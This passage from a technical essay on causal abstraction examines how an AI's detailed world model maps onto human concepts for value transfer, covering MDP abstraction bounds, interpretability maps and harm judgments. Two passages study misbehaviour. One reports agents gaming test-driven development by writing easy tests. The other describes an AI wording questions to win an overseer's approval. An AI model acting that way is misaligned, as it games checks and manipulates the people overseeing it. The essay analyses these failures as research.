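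The test used two simulators of an epidemic, and the algorithm had to choose one community to lock down. It ran 20 trials in the coarse simulator and 100 in the fine one. With a narrow enough margin, it lost less reward than a standard algorithm that used only the fine simulator. The advantage shrank as the margin widened and more poor choices remained. In this test, the best community in the fine simulator was part of the best community in the coarse one, so a narrow margin carried little risk.

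For the cholesterol options, the margin would be more than 9, while the coarse scores differ by at most 0.4, so the algorithm would discard nothing. It would still find the good drug, because it tries both in the fine model instead of choosing between them by cost. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the error, which sets the margin, may be unknown.

### Sequences of decisions

Many plans involve a series of choices, and small errors can accumulate over them. Researchers in reinforcement learning model such plans as Markov decision processes. In each state, an action earns a reward and leads to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a factor γ, which is less than 1.

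Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider a coarse process that merges two states only if, for every action, their optimal values differ by at most ε. The optimal value of an action is the total reward from taking it and then acting as well as possible. They prove that following the best coarse policy in the fine process loses at most

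2ε/(1 − γ)².

The proof first shows that coarse values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the fine ones. Choosing an action by the coarse values then loses at most twice that, as in the bound above, and adding up these losses over later steps gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ). The result holds however the coarse process weights the states it merges, so it still holds if the AI changes the mix of those states.

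Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the maximum total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of 10. If γ is 0.99, the bound on the loss is 200, which exceeds the maximum reward of 100, so it guarantees nothing. To get a useful guarantee, an AI that plans far ahead needs concepts that are much more accurate at each step.

Total cholesterol fails at any useful ε because T=1 merges the worst and best outcomes that either diet or either drug produces.

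Merging states that have similar rewards and lead to similar next states is closer to what causal abstraction requires, but its guarantee is much weaker because small errors in many transition probabilities add up. With 1,000 states, γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, Abel and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of about 18,000 on the loss, when the maximum possible loss is 10. These are worst cases, and in their experiments approximate merging made tasks much smaller with limited loss.

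Later work uses similar worst-case measures. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) measures the distortion at a merged state by the largest difference in optimal value between any two of its members. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a limit on what an agent can lose by treating merged states as one, and shows that the limit is tight up to a constant factor, so it can't be substantially improved without further assumptions.

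Merging states without losing any value requires stronger conditions. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies when the best policy of the coarse process is also best in the original. Mappings that preserve the structure of the process can guarantee this, but most methods of merging states provide no way to check it. Abel and colleagues note that finding an exact abstraction often requires solving the original problem, which defeats the purpose. In *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026), the terms that bound the loss likewise depend on the unknown optimal values, so the paper derives a looser but computable bound.

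### Remedies and their costs

An AI that can predict each method's outcome should break ties by value transfer, since this takes little effort and picks the good drug. Other remedies matter when the AI's predictions or the state map may be wrong, or when it has only the human's scores.

Pessimistic scoring is one of them. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to build a coarse process by merging states. Averaging over the merged states gives no guarantee, so the result can be too high or too low. If the coarse process instead records the range of each probability, or lets an opponent choose which merged state the agent is in, the true value always lies between the resulting worst and best cases. The version with an opponent led to the best performance in their experiments, although the method has to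 analyse the whole original process first.

The table applies this idea to the cholesterol options, ignoring costs. It also subtracts a penalty for departing from past practice, equal to the average error divided by the method's past share (d/p).

| Way of scoring | Diet 0 | Diet 1 | Good drug | Harmful drug | Loss from the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's model | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 5 |
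| Worst case whenever T=1 | −0.8 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0.9 |
| Worst case for the drugs only | 0.1 | 0.25 | −4 | −4 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of d/p | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −8.5 | 0.75 |
| Value transfer | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

Pessimism prevents the disaster but also gives up the good drug. It also makes the AI choose the worse diet if applied to the diets, whose mix of outcomes people already know. The d/p penalty becomes infinite for a new method, so it rules out the discoveries people might want from a capable AI. The robust method of Felekis and colleagues wouldn't replace either remedy. It averages over interventions to keep computation practical, so a rarely used drug would have little influence on the result.

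Another remedy is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* discusses *quantilisation*, in which the AI takes a distribution of actions that people trust and chooses at random from its best-scoring fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. Suppose the trusted distribution is past practice for T←1, which used a harmful drug in one case in ten, and that drug scores slightly higher because it is cheaper. Choosing from the top half gives the harmful drug to 20 per cent of people, for an average value of 0, and choosing from the top tenth gives it to everyone. If past practice had used it in only one case in a thousand, choosing from the top tenth would still give an average value of 0.95.

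*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, and doesn't expect the protection to be worth that loss. It traces the approach to the intuition that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimisation than behaving as intended. That isn't always true, because when the two drugs tie, the harmful one is as easy to find as the good one.

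The DeepMind report is more hopeful about short planning horizons and cites an experiment on a proxy that fails under optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents doing test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code. Passing the tests is a proxy for good code, but an agent that writes both can do well by writing easy tests. The experiment showed that training without credit for later outcomes, combined with overseer approval, can avoid such multi-step exploits, because the agent gains nothing at the test-writing stage from making the next stage easier. This training wouldn't help in the drug example, where the harm takes a single step and the overseer approves "set T to 1".

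Asking people works if the question distinguishes between the methods. The AI can compute the value of each method of setting T to 1, find that the values range from −4 to 1, and explain in its question that one drug makes everyone ill and the other makes nobody ill. The human can answer without new concepts because her model already includes disease.

Asking her also makes her approval a new proxy. If the AI can word its own questions and benefits when she says yes, it can search for descriptions that win her approval just as it searches for plans, and the same calculation about rare errors applies to her judgment. A fixed rule for what each question must report, such as the predicted outcomes of every method under consideration, leaves the AI much less to search over.

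## Separate clusters or distributed representations

Value transfer and the remedies described above need a state map that identifies human concepts among the AI's variables. Constructive abstraction requires each concept to have its own cluster of those variables. In the example of the hospital room with two beds, this requirement ruled out a correct state map that strong abstraction allowed. Strong abstraction also fails in a smaller example.

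### Two bits for two people

Suppose the human's model has two unconnected variables. Y₁ is 1 if Ann is well, and Y₂ is 1 if Bob is well. The AI stores the same facts in two bits, X₁ = Y₁ xor Y₂ and X₂ = Y₂. X₁ is therefore 1 if exactly one of Ann and Bob is well. The AI computes both bits from outside factors, and neither bit affects the other.

The bits X₁ and X₂ determine everything the human cares about, since Y₁ = X₁ xor X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. Separate clusters would assign one bit to each person, but whether Ann is well (Y₁) depends on both bits. The table starts from a state in which Ann is well and Bob is ill.

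| Operation | X₁ | X₂ | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | well | ill |
| X₂←1 | 1 | 1 | ill | well |
| X₁←0 | 0 | 0 | ill | ill |
| Recode, make Bob well, recode back | 0 | 1 | well | well |

Setting X₂ to 1 leaves both values possible for Ann's health, so the induced map ω_τ pairs it with "make Bob well". The human expects this to leave Ann's health unchanged, but it makes her ill. Setting X₁ corresponds to no intervention on Ann's or Bob's health, and no setting of the bits corresponds to making only Ann well. Both requirements of strong abstraction therefore fail.

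The AI's knowledge is correct. Curing Bob would change both bits, but setting X₂ alone changes the AI's record in a way that no treatment would. The last row avoids this problem with an invertible recoding that replaces (X₁, X₂) with (X₁ xor X₂, X₂). The new bits are Ann's health and Bob's health, so we can set either one and then convert back.

### Alignment maps and the interventions they permit

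An *alignment map* is an invertible function that re-expresses the fine model's variables as an equal number of new ones. A coarse model is a *distributed abstraction* of a fine model if it is a constructive abstraction of the re-expressed fine model. The hospital room example qualifies, because we can re-express the bed assignment and the health of the patient in each bed as the bed assignment, Ann's health and Bob's health.

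Geiger et al. give the underlying construction in *Causal Abstraction*. To compute the new variables, the re-expressed model converts them to the old ones, runs the old equations and converts the result back. To set a new variable in the original model, one runs the old equations, converts the result to the new variables, overwrites the one being set and converts back. They prove that the re-expressed model is an exact transformation of the original if these are the only interventions allowed.

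In terms of the old variables, the operation is not a hard intervention, because the value X₁ receives depends on the value the equations would have given it. It is closer to "raise every pension by a tenth" than to "set every pension to 1,000". Geiger and co-authors still require such operations to behave like hard interventions in two ways. If two of them act on different new variables, their order must not matter, and if they act on the same one, the second must override the first. Changing the tens digit of a stored number to 7 meets both conditions. Flipping a bit fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

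Lorenz and Tull's general account also covers distributed abstraction. They prefer maps from coarse questions to fine ones, which suits the two-bit case. ω_τ cannot translate any setting of the bits as "make Ann well", but a map in the other direction can send "make Ann well" to the recoded operation.

The strongest reason to allow recoding is that an AI's world model is probably inside a neural network. The fine variables are then the neurons' activations, each a single number. Many researchers think that one neuron often contributes to several concepts and that a concept is often spread across many neurons. If so, a definition that requires separate clusters of neurons would exclude most human concepts even when the network represents them accurately.

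A rotation separates Englberger and Dhami's perpendicular concepts, but no recoding can give each of three concepts its own variable when there are only two variables.

### Too many maps fit

There are 24 invertible ways to recode two bits as two bits. If nothing else depends on the bits and all four combinations can occur, the human's model is a distributed abstraction under all 24 recodings, but only one of them labels both people correctly.

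Requiring separate clusters does not prevent wrong labels. If someone labels X₁ "Ann is well" and X₂ "Bob is well" without recoding either variable, this labelling counts as a constructive abstraction and the correct one does not. Value transfer would then give the highest score to the state where both bits are 1, even though Ann is ill in that state.

Adding effects reduces the number of maps. If both models include the fact that Ann goes to work exactly when she is well, four maps remain. If they also include the same fact about Bob, only the correct map remains. This counting isn't in the papers, but it suggests that people could identify a concept by including enough of its effects in the models. That doesn't work in a neural network without some limit on the map.

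### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted alignment maps almost any coarse model fits almost any network. Their coarse models are algorithms that compute an answer from an input through intermediate variables. They consider only interventions that set variables to values that some input, perhaps combined with earlier interventions of the same kind, would produce. In this restricted sense, any algorithm is a distributed abstraction of any network if five assumptions hold:

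- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer of the network.
- From every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a matching order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network gives the same answer as the algorithm for every input.

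The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many patterns of activations occur at a layer, but a real variable can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore give each pattern a different value on every new variable, so each new variable alone identifies the whole pattern. Anything the algorithm has computed from the input can be looked up from any one of them.

Now suppose someone replaces one new variable with its value from a different input. The resulting combination usually never occurs in normal operation, so the map can convert it to any unused pattern of activations. It is defined to pick out one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map itself computes that answer. Uncountably many patterns lead to each answer, so there are always enough.

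Suppose a network has memorised which patients to treat, and its answers always match the rule "treat people who are ill and willing". If the patients' files determine who is willing, some alignment map gives the network a variable for willingness. Replacing that variable's value for a willing patient with its value for an unwilling patient makes the network withhold treatment, as the rule predicts. But another map works equally well for any other rule that gives the same answers, including one that doesn't involve willingness. Passing this intervention test is therefore no evidence that the network has the concept of willingness, or that it would respect the wishes of an unwilling patient whose file is unlike the ones it memorised.

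The theorem doesn't show that distributed abstraction is empty when the definition covers every intervention. But people who study real networks usually test only restricted interventions, so the stronger definition does little in practice to protect them from empty claims.

### What happened in untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps with *distributed alignment search*. The method first chooses which new variables represent which concept, then adjusts the map until interventions change the network's answers the way they change the algorithm's. They scored each map by its *interchange intervention accuracy*. In each test, they ran the network on one input but gave some of the new variables the values they would have on another input, and made the same replacement in the algorithm. The score is the share of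 tests in which the network and the algorithm gave the same answer.

One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With an eight-layer non-linear map, accuracy reached 100 per cent at every model size, even when the models' parameters were still random. After full training, only the two larger models could do the task.

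An untrained model can't do the task, and replacing a sentence's values with values from the same sentence doesn't change the model's output. The perfect score must therefore come from tests that combined different sentences, where the choice of map can affect the outcome.

In the other task, the input was two pairs of lists, with four numbers in each list. The answer was yes if the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent on the first layer of a small untrained network in the best of five runs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

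In trained networks, a rotation was much less accurate at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate variables were easier to find in the earlier layers. A non-linear map was almost perfect at every layer, so its accuracy gave no such evidence about their location.

Neither experiment with untrained networks meets the theorem's assumptions, because those networks don't solve the tasks. The second task also has uncountably many inputs, which breaks another assumption. So the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

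Accuracy on the first task was low when the test sentences contained names that the training sentences didn't. For an algorithm that copies the first list into its intermediate variable, every kind of map scored only about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, since the network's activations seem to contain the list.

### A linear map can also find something that isn't there

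Allowing only *linear* maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones, rules out the theorem's construction, which needs much more freedom. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that researchers using linear maps can still attribute to a network a concept it doesn't use.

One thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but affects nothing. A linear map can still make gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

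Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and suppose the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, with n = −1. We can recode (g, n) as (g, n − g), which is an invertible linear map.

For a masculine subject, the new variables are (−1, 0). Replacing the first with 1, the value for a feminine subject, and converting back gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the model writes "are". The reverse replacement gives n = −3, so the model writes "is". The recoded variable for gender appears to control the verb, although changing g in the original model has no effect on it.

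A *parasite feature*, as Sutter and colleagues call it, combines one direction in the network's activations that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two directions if the inputs in each group lie close enough together, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Taken literally, the definition also requires the model to give the right answer when an input's values are replaced with themselves, which changes nothing. The result therefore applies only if the model already follows the algorithm, or if the tests are limited to replacements that change the feature.

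They found the spurious gender rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the new variables. The same kind of map revealed a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, for sums of two-digit numbers. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had considered this variable a plausible part of how such a model adds, but rotations alone hadn't revealed it.

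When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. They conclude that the dimensions can control the answer but aren't needed to produce it. They also note that models can compensate for missing parts, so the test isn't conclusive.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of linking is always a mistake. Makelov et al. described a similar illusion, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. Wu et al. replied that a genuine feature can also use such a direction. *Parasite Features* objects instead that the two linked directions are causally unrelated when the model runs normally. It gives only conditions that should usually be sufficient for directions to be unrelated in this way, and acknowledges that a general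 definition is difficult.

### Limits on the map

The table applies four possible limits to the correct two-bit recoding, the theorem's look-up map, and the parasite feature with g and n. The two-bit case again assumes that Ann goes to work when she is well. The table's judgments are inferences from the examples.

| Limit | Two-bit recoding | Look-up map | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map is linear | rejects | rejects | accepts |
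| The map is simple | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| The map works on unseen cases | accepts | rejects if they are new enough | accepts |
| Every part the map combines has an effect by itself | accepts | may accept | rejects |

The two-bit map isn't linear when the bits are ordinary numbers. Every invertible linear map that separates Ann's health from Bob's has an inverse that sometimes gives a value the AI never stores, such as X₁ = −1. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, so a linear map could miss real concepts.

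In one test, linear maps tracked learning better than the eight-layer map. Their accuracy on the name task rose roughly in step with the ability of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, while the eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues write that they can't formally justify concluding from this that the concept is stored linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they can learn part of the task.

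Testing with new names showed that one map had memorised its training sentences. But in other tests, maps worked on held-out data even for untrained networks, and the parasite features also passed tests on unseen cases. For value transfer, the unseen cases should include situations that the AI's own plans would create.

Mechanism-level abstraction matches each step of the coarse model with steps of the fine one. It seems to add little after an unrestricted recoding, because the theorem's construction already gives the algorithm's intermediate variables the right values after earlier interventions. To be a stricter limit, it has to apply to the network's original parts. In the example with g and n, changing g by itself never affects the verb, which exposes the parasite feature. In the two-bit case, changing either bit by itself changes whether Ann goes to work. This test may not reject a look-up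 map, since nearly every neuron in a network can have some effect.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* is a compromise between separate clusters and free recoding. It starts from fine variables that influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors, and proves that the model of these factors is a uniform transformation of the fine model. One fine variable can contribute to several factors. To make the factors identifiable, the paper assumes that each has *anchors*, which are fine variables that influence only that factor or are influenced only by it.

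This would allow the shared bus in the earlier example, because each person's car contributes only to that person's access to work, provided the factors also have effects of their own. It would exclude the two-bit case, because X₂ contributes to both people's health and nothing contributes to Bob's alone. The method finds its factors without using information about what people care about, so someone still has to check whether a factor is the concept that a person's values refer to.

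A limit on complexity allows the two-bit map and rules out look-up tables, but there is no agreed way to set the limit. In the Pythia model, the eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The complexity of the map a concept needs can therefore be evidence of what a network has learned. A comparison with an untrained network of the same size would help, because a concept that needs an equally complex map in both is probably in the map rather than the network.

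Researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but neither proposal settled the question.

A preference for simple maps can also replace what a person values with a proxy. "The patient signed the form" may need a simpler map than "the patient was willing", and the two may agree in nearly every case that people can test. A planner using the simpler map could then satisfy the proxy by collecting signatures from unwilling patients. The simplest map that passes is therefore only a candidate, which still needs testing on cases where the two concepts differ, such as patients who signed under pressure.

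## Counterfactual, harm and actual-causation judgments

So far, the human's utility has depended only on the state that an action produces. People also care about who caused an outcome and whether someone would have been better off if things had gone differently. Two models can agree about the results of every allowed action and still disagree about these things.

### The same trial results, different counterfactuals

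Take a patient who is ill on diet 0. How likely is it that she would have been ill on diet 1?

If, in the AI's model, a person's cholesterol on one diet is independent of what it would be on the other, the answer is 0.05, the ordinary rate of disease on diet 1. The human's model gives 0.5. In the human's model, a context fixes a person's total on each diet, plus a chance factor that decides whether a total of 1 makes that person ill. This patient is ill, so her chance factor must be the one that makes her ill at a total of 1, and it stays the same when we change her diet. She would therefore be ill on diet 1 whenever her total there would be 1, which has probability 0.5 if the two totals are independent.

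| Model | Chance that a patient ill on diet 0 would be ill on diet 1 | Share of everyone who would be ill on diet 1 but well on diet 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's model, the two diets independent | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| AI's model, nobody's cholesterol switches | 1 | 3% |
| Human's model, the two totals independent | 0.5 | 4% |

All three rows give the same probabilities for each diet considered separately. The human's model is therefore an exact transformation of the AI's in either population, and no trial of the diets can distinguish the rows.

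The difference can change a decision. Suppose everyone is on diet 0 and the AI considers moving them to diet 1, which is worth 0.15 more per person. The human also subtracts 3.5 for each person the move makes ill. That penalty averages 0.17 per person in the first row, 0.105 in the second and 0.14 in the third. The move is worthwhile under her model, and under the AI's if nobody switches, but it is a mistake in the first population.

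This happens because she treats diet 0 as the status quo. If she also penalised diet 0 for each person it makes ill who would have been well on diet 1, the counterfactuals would cancel, because the number harmed by diet 1 minus the number harmed by diet 0 is 3 per cent of people whatever the mix of constitutions.

Some judgments that sound counterfactual need only the probabilities of outcomes under single interventions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) measures how blameworthy an action is for a bad outcome. It takes the probability of the outcome after the action, subtracts its probability after an alternative, and reduces the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more. In one example, six people die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five still die, but the sixth dies with probability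 only 0.2. If he does nothing, his blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring costs, 0.8 for the sixth. Each probability concerns one intervention at a time, so an exact transformation preserves the comparison. For example, assigning diet 1 instead of diet 0 raises the risk of disease by 0.03 in every row of the table.

### Why agreement in every context is enough

A uniform transformation uses one context map κ for all the allowed interventions. If a person in context u would have coarse outcome x after intervention i and outcome y after intervention j, then the coarse context κ(u) gives x after ω(i) and y after ω(j). So the joint probabilities match as well:

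P(x after i, and y after j) = P(x after ω(i), and y after ω(j)),

provided that each coarse context gets the total probability of the fine contexts that κ sends to it. An exact transformation guarantees only that x has the right probability after i and that y has the right probability after j.

The proviso about probabilities is needed because, when nobody's cholesterol switches, the human's equations are right and a context map exists, but she still answers 0.5 instead of 1 if she assumes that the two totals are independent. That assumption fits the trial results perfectly. In the first population, changing her probabilities wouldn't be enough, because about 1.8 per cent of people have a total of 1 on both diets but are ill on only one, and no context in her model produces that combination.

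Lorenz and Tull define *counterfactual abstraction*, which requires this joint agreement directly. The definition uses several copies of a model that share the same outside factors. Each copy receives a different intervention, and some of its variables are read off. A coarse model is a counterfactual abstraction if, for every such arrangement, the coarse copies give the same joint probabilities as the fine copies do after τ is applied. Interventions must set whole clusters. Only the endogenous variables need clusters, so the definition doesn't require a context map. Restricting it to a chosen list of questions gives Q-tau consistency. Total cholesterol fails the definition because T←1 covers two drugs with opposite effects. The variable K (none, harmful or protected) satisfies it, given the right probabilities.

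The projected abstractions of Xia and Bareinboim decide at random whether a total of 1 means LDL or HDL. If the model draws the kind of cholesterol separately for each diet, a patient ill on diet 0 would be ill on diet 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is right for the first population. A single draw for both diets gives 0.5. But if nobody switches, the single draw is right, and separate draws would give 0.1 instead of the correct 1. Both arrangements fit every trial of the diets, so the modeller has to use the fine model to choose between them.

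### When the coarse model has no definite counterfactuals

Beckers looks at cases where a deterministic fine model has a coarse summary that isn't deterministic. In one example, X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and Y and A both copy X. The coarse model replaces X with Z, which records only whether X is at most 40. Given only that X is at most 40, Y is 10 with probability 1/40, but given also that A is 10, Y is certain to be 10. Beckers argues that if the values of X are the finest level of detail in reality, no realistic extra variable can make the coarse model deterministic.

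One natural response is to look up coarse counterfactuals in the fine model. This requires two further sets of probabilities, one for which fine value lies behind each coarse value and one for how someone would carry out each coarse intervention. Beckers thinks the idea is worth pursuing but sets it aside for three reasons:

- A realistic deterministic fine model may not exist.
- For concepts such as "civil war" or "being grateful", nobody has decided how the meaning relates to microscopic facts, so there is no stable state map.
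- "Set T to 1" becomes "set LDL alone or HDL alone", and Judea Pearl concluded that precise probabilities for such either-or interventions depend on ad hoc assumptions.

The first reason is weaker when the fine model is an AI's own program, because people can run that program. The second is a problem for value transfer in general, because U(τ(v)) is undefined wherever τ(v) is. The third is the familiar problem with the drugs.

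Beckers instead uses a probabilistic model as it stands, provided it leaves out no causes, and treats outcomes under different settings of a variable's direct causes as independent. For the patient above, this rule gives 0.05 in a model with only diet and disease, but 0.5 in the human's model, because her illness already shows how she responds to a total of 1. The 0.5 is wrong for the first population because the human's model leaves out a cause of disease, the kind of cholesterol. If nobody switches, both answers are wrong, since constitution is then a missing cause as well. So the rule helps a person only if someone who knows the fine model can tell her whether her model is complete.

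### Who broke the bottle

Two models can agree on every counterfactual about their shared variables and still disagree about what caused an event. The usual test for causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test, but most people would still say that it shattered the bottle.

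Halpern's modified definition of *actual cause* handles this case. X=x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if it meets these conditions:

- X=x and the outcome both happened.
- If we set X to some other value, while holding some set W of other variables at the values they actually had, the outcome doesn't happen.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is the usual but-for test. In Suzy's case, W contains the variable for whether Billy throws. He didn't throw, so we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, and the bottle doesn't break.

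Now suppose Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first. The fine model has variables for the two throws, whether each rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. The coarse model leaves out the hits and has the bottle shatter if either of them throws.

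In the fine model, Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle doesn't break if we remove her throw while holding fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The coarse model has no variables for hits, so we can't hold them fixed. Removing either throw leaves the other to break the bottle, so neither is a cause by itself. Removing both keeps the bottle from breaking, so the two throws are a cause together, and the model doesn't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

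Yet the models agree about every intervention on the throws and the bottle, in every context. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) calls the fine model a *conservative extension* of the coarse one. The two have the same contexts, and each old variable takes the same value in both whenever someone sets all the other old variables. The paper proves that every statement about the old variables, including counterfactual ones, then has the same truth value in both models. It also describes the added variables in the rock example as turning Billy's throw from a cause into a non-cause. (Under the modified definition, his throw goes from being part of a joint cause to having no part in it.)

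Even counterfactual abstraction doesn't preserve judgments about causes. Strong abstraction, read literally, would rule out the coarse model because the omitted hits have effects, but the later cluster-based versions allow it.

### From causes to harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm in terms of actual causation. Its causal models include an outcome variable, a utility for each outcome and a *default utility*. An event harms someone if the actual outcome's utility for that person is below the default, and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

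Suppose the bottle held Ann's medicine, and the default is that she has it. In a model that includes the hits, Suzy harmed Ann and Billy didn't. In a model without the hits, neither throw alone harmed her, but the two together did. In the paper's military version, a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died either way, but the authors hold that the drone harmed them.

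In their example of a self-driving car, the harm verdict depends on the intermediate variables in the same way. A stationary car blocks the road, and the system steers into the safety fence, mildly injuring the driver, Bob. This outcome is worth 0.5 to Bob, while escaping injury is worth 1, which is the default, and hitting the stationary car is worth 0. The model has variables for hitting the fence and for hitting the car. If we hold fixed that Bob's car didn't hit the stationary one and remove the steering, Bob is unhurt, so the steering harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because with nothing held fixed, he would have hit the stationary car without the steering.

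If we drop the two collision variables, removing the steering always leads to the crash, and the system didn't harm Bob. (This second calculation isn't in the paper.) Bob claims that the system could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both obstacles. If he is right, a model that includes this option makes the harm strict. An abstraction can therefore change a harm verdict by leaving out either an alternative action or an intermediate step.

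Value transfer also has to carry over the default, which the human's utility function doesn't contain. The paper's examples are a man who doesn't give his friend a set of golf clubs and one who doesn't tip his waiter. The causal structure is the same, but an American waiter can expect a tip, so withholding it harms him, while a friend has no particular claim to golf clubs. An AI given only the value of each outcome couldn't tell these cases apart.

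Options with identical outcome rates can also differ in harm. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the others. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, so a coarse model with only treatment and survival can't distinguish them, but doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Richens, Beard and Thompson had earlier explained this preference by saying that Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, those it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and his co-authors put the figures at 16 and 20 per cent, partly because they also compare the treatments with each other. The 16 per cent appears to be the 20 per cent who die under Treatment 1 multiplied by the 80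 per cent chance that Treatment 2 would have cured them.

The same paper points out that people may feel very differently about two policies that each harm 1,000 people in 100,000 if one policy harms only members of a particular group. A state map that keeps the total number of people harmed but not who they are loses this difference too.

### Do verdicts survive more detail?

Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, argue that a theory of causation should behave predictably when a model is made more or less detailed. Engineers would like to find the cause of a failure in a small abstract model and then trace it in the real system. They suggest two requirements. *Correctness* means every cause in the abstract model refines into a cause in the detailed one. *Completeness* means the abstraction of every cause in the detailed model is a cause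 in the abstract one.

The rock-throwing example violates both. The two throws together are a cause in the coarse model, but not in the fine one, where Suzy's throw is enough. Suzy's throw by itself is a cause in the fine model but not in the coarse one. Gössler and colleagues knew of no work on the question for structural causal models, and Beckers and Halpern left it open the following year.

Part of correctness holds, by an argument that these papers don't give. Suppose a single coarse variable is an actual cause by itself, and the two models agree in every context under interventions on whole clusters. If we set that variable's cluster to fine values that map to the alternative value, and hold the clusters for W at their actual fine values, the outcome doesn't happen, because the models agree. The cluster therefore meets the first two conditions for a cause, and a minimal subset of it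 that still meets them is an actual cause in the fine model.

A person whose model meets that standard can therefore trust a result that one particular thing caused an outcome, though perhaps only part of that thing was the cause. She can't trust a result that something was not a cause as much. Suzy's throw and the car's steering were not causes in the coarse models above, but both were causes once detail was added. Results about joint causes can also change, since with more detail one of the joint causes may turn out not to be a cause, as happened with Billy's throw.

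Two later papers prove soundness for procedures that search for causes. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) uses a definition of actual causation that requires certain runs of a system to exist and a property to hold for all runs of another kind. The method shows that a run exists by finding it in a simplified system that contains only some of the real runs. It shows that a property always holds by checking a simplified system that contains all the real runs and possibly some impossible ones. If the result is unclear, it adds detail to the simplified systems. Every cause it reports is genuine, but it may miss some.

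*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) does something similar for systems that involve chance, and proves that any cause its technique finds is an actual cause in the detailed model. If the technique finds none, it splits the merged state with the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability of reaching the effect. In the cholesterol example, that state would be T=1, and splitting it separates the harmful case from the protected one, as K does.

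These results make it safer for an AI to search its own detailed model using simpler ones. They provide no assurance about a human's model, which wasn't built by this procedure.

### Adding variables or judging in the fine model

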